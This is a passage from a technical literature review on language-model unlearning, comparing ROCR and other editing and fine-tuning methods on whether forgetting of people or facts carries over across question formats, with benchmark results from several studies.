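ROCR responds only to the key vector that the name "Stephen King" produces. A question about when the author of *Carrie* was born never triggers it. A question that writes the name in another script or uses King's pen name, Richard Bachman, probably doesn't either, and nor does a reverse question that describes King and asks who he is. Even the very weak adversary that Ye and colleagues assume could easily ask these plain-language questions.

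ORT has no questions that omit the name, so it can't detect this kind of leakage. Its four formats vary the text around the name and how the model must answer, and ROCR was designed to be insensitive to both. The results are evidence that ROCR is robust to changes in task format and answer tokens, but they don't establish the broader claim of form-independence.

The nearest evidence comes from *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (Han, Gutiérrez-Basulto and colleagues, 2026). Their method, CAE, also edits MLPs at the last token of a name, but it pushes the model towards answers like "unknown" and calculates the edit from dozens of facts about each person. Han and colleagues report that CAE does relatively worse when a question doesn't mention the name, as when a synonym replaces it. Their results for such rewordings are mixed. On Llama 3.1 the score,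 which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.856 to 0.234, one of the weaker results, but on Llama 3 it fell from 0.590 to 0.068. Questions in other languages were a clearer weakness on Llama 3, where the score fell by only about half, from 0.456 to 0.230.

### Other edits used for unlearning

No other group seems to have published a test of ROCR. Han and colleagues used 100 people from RWKU and the same Llama 3 model, but did not include ROCR in their comparison. Independent evidence on whether editing solves the format problem therefore has to come from tests of similar editing methods.

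Editing a model's weights doesn't by itself make forgetting carry over from one question format to another. In tests by Han and colleagues, MEMIT, a standard method for changing many facts at once, lowered Llama 3's score on simple questions from 0.718 to 0.159, but its score on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.759 to 0.818. CAE lowered the simple-question score to 0.092 and the multiple-choice score to 0.300, so much more of its forgetting carried over. It also damaged neighbouring facts more than MEMIT did, cutting the score on them from 90.7 to 72.2 out of 100.

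Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Editing as Unlearning*, had earlier made the general case for such methods. They treat unlearning as a special case of editing in which the new answer is a refusal. In one experiment, they had Llama 2 forget 40 real-world facts and scored how much of the correct answer appeared in its replies. The original model scored 0.82. After AlphaEdit, it scored 0.08 on the forgotten facts and 0.69 on the others. After DPO, it scored 0.36 and 0.45. When GPT-4 reworded the questions, the score on the forgotten facts rose to 0.14 for AlphaEdit and 0.52 for DPO. These results are encouraging for editing, but Li and colleagues didn't test task formats other than questions.

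Li and colleagues also found that ROME, the original rank-one method, severely damaged the model when it had to edit many facts. ROME and MEMIT recovered when the researchers merged every five questions into one with a single refusal as the answer. ROCR avoids this problem for a single person because it edits the concept once, however many questions there are about it.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroUnlearn*, redirect the unwanted fact to a neutral state, such as the one for the token that ends a text. Where ROCR adds a matrix to $W$, ZeroUnlearn multiplies $W$ by one:

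$$W_{\text{new}} = D\,W, \qquad m_f^{\top} D = 0$$

Here $m_f$ is the MLP's original output for the fact. The condition on $D$ prevents the edited MLP from producing any output in the direction of $m_f$, whatever its input. ROCR's projection restricts which inputs the edit affects, so it protects other knowledge but doesn't guarantee that the old output disappears. ZeroUnlearn does guarantee this, but any other fact that used the same direction loses it as well. An added penalty for changing the output on general text limits this damage.

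For large batches, Lin and colleagues switch to a variant that adds a matrix and protects other inputs with a projection, much as ROCR does. They used it to unlearn 1,000 facts from a small Llama model. On a set of sentence completions, the average probability of the original answer fell from 22.10% to zero, and on paraphrases from 19.60% to 5.10%. Accuracy on neighbouring facts fell from 20.59% to 12.41%. On a set of questions, the same variant lowered the answer probability only from 33.76% to 25.29%. The two sets contain different facts, so format may not be the cause of the difference, but the gap is large enough to call for a test like ORT.

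ROCR has not been tested at a comparable scale, since Ye and colleagues unlearned one person at a time. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) notes that ROME works well for single edits but degrades as they accumulate, because related edits interfere with each other. Han and colleagues saw something similar when they removed five people from one model in sequence. The people already removed stayed forgotten, but after three removals the score for the fourth person had dropped from 0.85 to 0.26, before the model had been edited to remove that person.

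## Later tests and other ways to make forgetting carry over

ORT changes the question format between training and testing. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, kept the same formats and changed only the questions, and still little of the forgetting carried over. Their benchmark, SciUnlearn, covers claims from scientific papers, which a developer might want to remove from a model after a retraction. For the computer science part, they had GPT-5 extract the claims and write eight questions about each, two in each of four formats: multiple choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank, and assertion-reason, where the model decides whether two statements are true and whether the second explains the first. After filtering, they split the questions into two sets of 536. Both sets cover the same claims and have the same number of questions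 in each format, so removing the claims tested in set 1 should also make the model fail on set 2.

Their main model was OLMo-3-7B, whose training data very likely include these papers. One of their methods, Gradient Difference (GD), combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on a retain set:

$$L_{\mathrm{GD}} = -w_f\,L_{\mathrm{forget}} + w_r\,L_{\mathrm{retain}}$$

Both losses are the usual ones for predicting the answer, and the weights $w_f$ and $w_r$ set the balance between them. After GD training on set 1, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 94.21% to 58.20% on set 1, but only from 89.17% to 88.24% on set 2. The error rates by format, in percent, were as follows:

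| Format | Set 1 (used in training) | Set 2 (new questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 15.2 | 6.5 |
| True/false | 67.3 | 0.0 |
| Fill-in-the-blank | 38.6 | 17.3 |
| Assertion-reason | 50.6 | 17.6 |

The true/false row may reflect an uneven split of true and false statements between the two sets. In the examples that Paul and colleagues print, the first true/false question about a claim is a true statement and the second is a false one. If the first questions mostly went into set 1, training on that set could have taught the model to answer "False" more often, which would make it look well informed on set 2. When the model was trained on set 2 instead, the pattern reversed, with 50 of 101 true/false answers wrong on set 2 and 1 of 101 wrong on set 1. An uneven split would explain both results, but Paul and colleagues don't report how many true and false statements each set contains.

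Without the true/false questions, the model still made 156 errors on set 1 and 61 on set 2, out of 435 each. The printed assertion-reason questions follow a similar pattern, since the second statement explains the first in one question and is false in the other. Without those as well, the model made 70 errors on set 1 and 31 on set 2, out of 265. So uneven labels may exaggerate the gap, but they don't account for all of it.

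This is a narrower failure than the ones Ye and colleagues described, because the model had been trained on all four formats. Training ran for 50 passes over set 1, ten times as many as in the ORT tests, and may have trained the model to fail on those particular questions. Some forgetting did carry over to a new format. The correct answers to 50 open-ended questions became less probable, with their average negative log-likelihood rising from 1.39 to 2.59. Without a matching figure for retained claims, it's hard to tell how much of this was general damage.

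Forgetting carried over much better in one of the medical tests, where Paul and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama 3 with NPO and a retain term. Training on set 1 lowered accuracy from 71.92% to 26.66% on that set and from 56.49% to 15.43% on set 2. But the MMLU score also fell, from 64.75% to 47.29%, and accuracy on set 2 ended up probably lower than guessing would give. The model may have learned to avoid correct answers, or stopped answering in the required form. Accuracy on the retained medical questions rose, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the damage.

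### Asking the same question in many wordings

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails on every wording of the question. They built a dataset about little-known historical events and had language models write 15 paraphrases of each question. They asked each paraphrase on its own, then again after three questions with their answers about knowledge the model should keep. Another language model judged the responses. Compared with asking each question once, this raised the measured share of facts that unlearned models still knew by up to 43 percentage points.

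The same procedure raised the original model's score by 31 points, so much of the increase comes from giving the model more attempts. If a model had an independent 5% chance of answering each wording correctly, it would succeed at least once in 15 attempts with probability

$$1 - 0.95^{15} \approx 0.54$$

The rule therefore only works when answers are hard to guess, like the dates, names and places in this dataset. A model guessing among four options would be right at least once in 15 attempts about 99% of the time, so the rule wouldn't work unchanged on ORT's multiple-choice questions.

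Singh and colleagues also used the rule on RWKU, with nine paraphrases per question, after making the small Phi-3 Mini model forget ten people at once. Before unlearning, 78.6% of the facts counted as known on direct questions and 91.0% on fill-in-the-blank sentences. RT barely lowered these figures, to 74.8% and 89.1%. NPO lowered them to 50.4% and 55.4%, and JensUn, their own method, to 6.1% and 16.3%. JensUn removed the most knowledge of any method that didn't wreck the model, but it still left more on fill-in-the-blank sentences than on direct questions.

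JensUn trains the model towards a short refusal, as RT does, but uses a different measure of distance from that refusal. RT's loss is equivalent to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. JensUn uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both distributions with their average $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P \parallel Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q \parallel M)$$

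This mainly changes the start of training. If $q$ is the probability of the next refusal token, the sizes of the two gradients at the model's output are

$$g_{\mathrm{KL}} = 2(1-q), \qquad g_{\mathrm{JSD}} = q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

With $q = 0.01$, these are 1.98 and about 0.05. RT therefore pushes hardest while the refusal is still unlikely, before the retain loss has anything to correct. JensUn pushes weakly at first, so its retain loss can keep up. On the historical events, JensUn lowered the share of facts the model knew from 76% to zero, while accuracy on retained questions fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%.

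In *Cascade*, Yu, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested how rewording affects unlearning of TOFU's invented authors. They used the original questions, paraphrases, indirect requests such as "Tell me about" the author, prompts with gaps, and demands to reproduce the memorised answer. Their method, also called Cascade, combines three losses. The first reduces activity in the parts of the model that respond more strongly to the forget set than to the retain set, the second makes the internal representations of forgotten answers harder to tell apart, and the third lowers the probability of those answers.

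Across the five kinds of prompt, Cascade's replies contained the exact answer 0.10% of the time on average, compared with 9.27% for the original model. Their overlap with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.043. NPO's replies never contained the exact answer, but their overlap was 0.268.

The low overlap doesn't necessarily mean better forgetting. A model that had never trained on the forgotten authors scored 0.304, because a plausible guess about a writer shares many words with the truth. Cascade's replies overlapped far less with the correct answers than that model's did, yet in the main tests on Llama-3.2-3B, Cascade gave those answers a somewhat higher probability (0.163 compared with 0.124). It seems to have changed the model's replies more than the knowledge stored in the model. When Yu and colleagues removed the loss that acts on answer probabilities, the overlap on the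 original questions rose from 0.018 to 0.830, close to the original model's 0.926. The two losses that act on the model's internals had little effect on their own.

Cascade's result on the cybersecurity part of WMDP is harder to dismiss. Yu and colleagues trained on running text and tested with multiple-choice questions, the combination in which GA and NPO leaked on ORT. Cascade lowered accuracy from 40.36% to 23.60%, about chance level, while MMLU rose slightly from 62.21% to 63.75%. NPO also lowered accuracy to near chance, at 27.58%, but its MMLU score fell to 31.57%. The original model scored only about 15 points above chance, so there was little knowledge to remove. Still, forgetting can evidently carry over from running text to multiple choice without damaging the model's general abilities.

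### Training on more kinds of question

A developer wouldn't need a complete list of question forms if forgetting spread from a few of them to the rest. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* with SUITE, a set of training and test questions covering 25 facts on each of four topics. For the 1986 *Challenger* disaster, a direct question asks how many seconds after liftoff the shuttle broke apart. A reverse question gives the 73 seconds and asks which shuttle broke apart then. An indirect question asks how far into the flight "the disaster of January 1986" occurred, without naming the shuttle.

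The training data contain direct and reverse questions, each in 15 variants that include fill-in-the-blank sentences. Indirect questions appear only in the test, and a different language model wrote the test variants. A fact counts as forgotten only if no variant reveals it. For comparison, Peleg and colleagues also trained on data in the style of the earlier historical-events dataset, with only direct questions and a less varied retain set. The table shows the share of *Challenger* facts that Llama-3.2-3B still knew after each kind of training, and its accuracy on retained questions, all in percent:

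| Method and training data | Direct | Direct or indirect | Reverse | Retained questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 92 | 92 | 100 | 51.1 |
| GD, older style | 0 | 12 | 8 | 23.8 |
| GD, SUITE | 4 | 4 | 0 | 45.2 |
| NPO, older style | 16 | 28 | 92 | 40.8 |
| NPO, SUITE | 8 | 12 | 0 | 39.8 |
| RMU, older style | 4 | 80 | 100 | 46.9 |
| RMU, SUITE | 8 | 68 | 96 | 49.8 |
| JensUn++, older style | 0 | 0 | 4 | 47.1 |
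| JensUn++, SUITE | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50.5 |

NPO's results with the older-style data fit the token explanation that Ye and colleagues proposed. Indirect questions have the same answers as direct ones, such as "73", which the training had already suppressed, and they revealed only three more facts. The model still answered 92% of reverse questions correctly, and these need answers such as "Challenger" that the training never suppressed.

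After training on SUITE, the reverse figure fell to zero. This was probably an easy case, because the reverse questions all ask for the same topic, so the model only has to stop giving one name. The indirect questions are a better test of whether forgetting spreads, since the model never trained on them. They revealed one additional fact for NPO and none for GD or JensUn++. Each fact accounts for 4 points, so small differences mean little. The retain data also changed between the two kinds of training, which could explain part of the improvement.

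These results weaken the claim that training on more question forms can't be enough. Forgetting can spread from the training questions to other wordings with the same answer, so a developer doesn't need to foresee every wording. New kinds of answer may still need their own examples, but there are far fewer kinds of answer than wordings, so listing the common ones seems feasible. However, all three of SUITE's question types call for a written answer, so the results don't show whether this training would also stop a model from picking the right letter in a multiple-choice question.

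The unlearning method matters as well as the questions. When Peleg and colleagues had the model unlearn all four SUITE topics one after another, it still knew 29% of the facts after NPO and 3% after JensUn++, their improved version of JensUn. JensUn++ lowered accuracy on retained questions only from 53.2% to 51.6%. Prompts in French or Spanish, role-play and other jailbreaks raised the share of facts still known by at most two percentage points for any method.

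JensUn++ keeps the Jensen-Shannon loss and makes three main changes. In some training examples, it starts the forbidden answer and trains the model to break off and refuse, so that a partial answer doesn't lead to the rest. It also rescales the forget loss during training to keep it balanced with the retain loss. Finally, it pairs forget and retain questions of the same form, so the model can't tell them apart by their wording. This last change addresses the problem with RT and DPO on ORT, where models refused questions that merely looked like the training questions.

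RMU failed with both kinds of training. At one layer, it pushes the hidden state $h_\theta(x)$ of an unwanted text $x$ towards its random target by minimising

$$\lVert h_\theta(x) - s\,c \rVert^2$$

where $c$ is a random direction and $s$ sets how far to push. A second term keeps the hidden states for retained text close to their original values. The loss doesn't mention any answer tokens, so one might expect RMU to depend less on form than NPO does. But with SUITE training, indirect questions raised the share of known facts from 8% to 68%.

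A likely reason is that the name triggered RMU's effect. With the older-style data, RMU disrupted the model's replies whenever "Challenger" appeared with a capital letter, even in a question about spelling, but not when "challenger" was in lower case. An indirect question doesn't contain the name. ROCR also acts on the representation of a name, so it may share this weakness.

### Training only the layers that look facts up

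An older remedy restricts which weights the training can change, rather than changing the questions. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) used the same account of factual recall as ROCR. If training changes only the later layers, which extract the answer, the fact stays in the model and another question format may still elicit it. They therefore fine-tuned only the MLPs that look up facts.

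They located these layers with probes, simple classifiers that predict an athlete's sport from the model's hidden states. They took the lookup layers to be those where the probes' accuracy rose sharply, which were layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and layers 2 to 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. ROCR's edits at layers 4 to 6 of Llama fall within that range.

In one test, the models had to forget which athletes play basketball and remember the sports of all the others. The training used sentences to complete, and the multiple-choice test offered four sports. These were the accuracies on the basketball players, in percent:

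| Weights that the training could change | Sentence completion | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Fact-lookup MLPs | 0.2 | 11.0 |
| All weights | 0.0 | 19.6 |
| All MLPs | 0.0 | 27.9 |
| Components found by attribution patching | 0.0 | 76.7 |
| Components found by causal tracing | 20.1 | 84.9 |

The last two rows come from automatic methods that look for the components that most influence the output. With attribution patching, the model failed on every sentence but still answered more than three quarters of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Guo and colleagues explain this by showing that such methods tend to select the later layers that extract answers. Training the wrong part of a model can therefore make forgetting depend much more on format than training the whole model does.

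Choosing the right part of the model to train helped less. Training only the lookup layers lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 8.6 percentage points more than training all the weights did, and both accuracies were below the 25% expected from guessing. The advantage was much larger when the task was to give individual athletes a new sport. Training only the lookup layers then made models choose the new sport in multiple-choice questions over 40 points more often than training any other set of weights did.

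The unlearning test was also unusually narrow, since a model could pass it by never answering "basketball". The probes only work when the possible answers fall into a few categories. For a more varied set of facts, Guo and colleagues had to trace the paths between MLPs and the components that extract answers, and choose the layers by hand. Cascade chooses its targets automatically, but it mostly selected attention components in deep layers, far from the ones that worked best here. This may partly explain why its internal losses had so little effect on their own.

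### What a developer needs to know in advance

Training on varied questions requires a list of the facts to remove and examples of the main kinds of answer. SUITE has 750 forget prompts for each topic, not counting retain questions. This method suits a request to remove a few details about someone, such as Steve Jobs's medical history (one of SUITE's topics), and keep the rest. It is less suited to a request to forget everything about a person, because nobody has a complete list of the facts about that person stored in the model.

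Developers who train only the lookup layers don't need to foresee question formats, but they still need the facts to train on. They also have to find those layers for each model, and perhaps for each type of fact. The results with automatic selection show how much harm choosing the wrong layers can do.

Once the developer has chosen the layers, ROCR needs only a name, a few sentences containing it and a suitable substitute. It doesn't need the facts or the question formats, so it is the most convenient of the three for forgetting a whole person. It is unsuitable for removing only Jobs's medical history, because it would redirect everything else about Jobs as well. It is also hard to apply to a dangerous procedure that people can describe in many ways without using a particular name.
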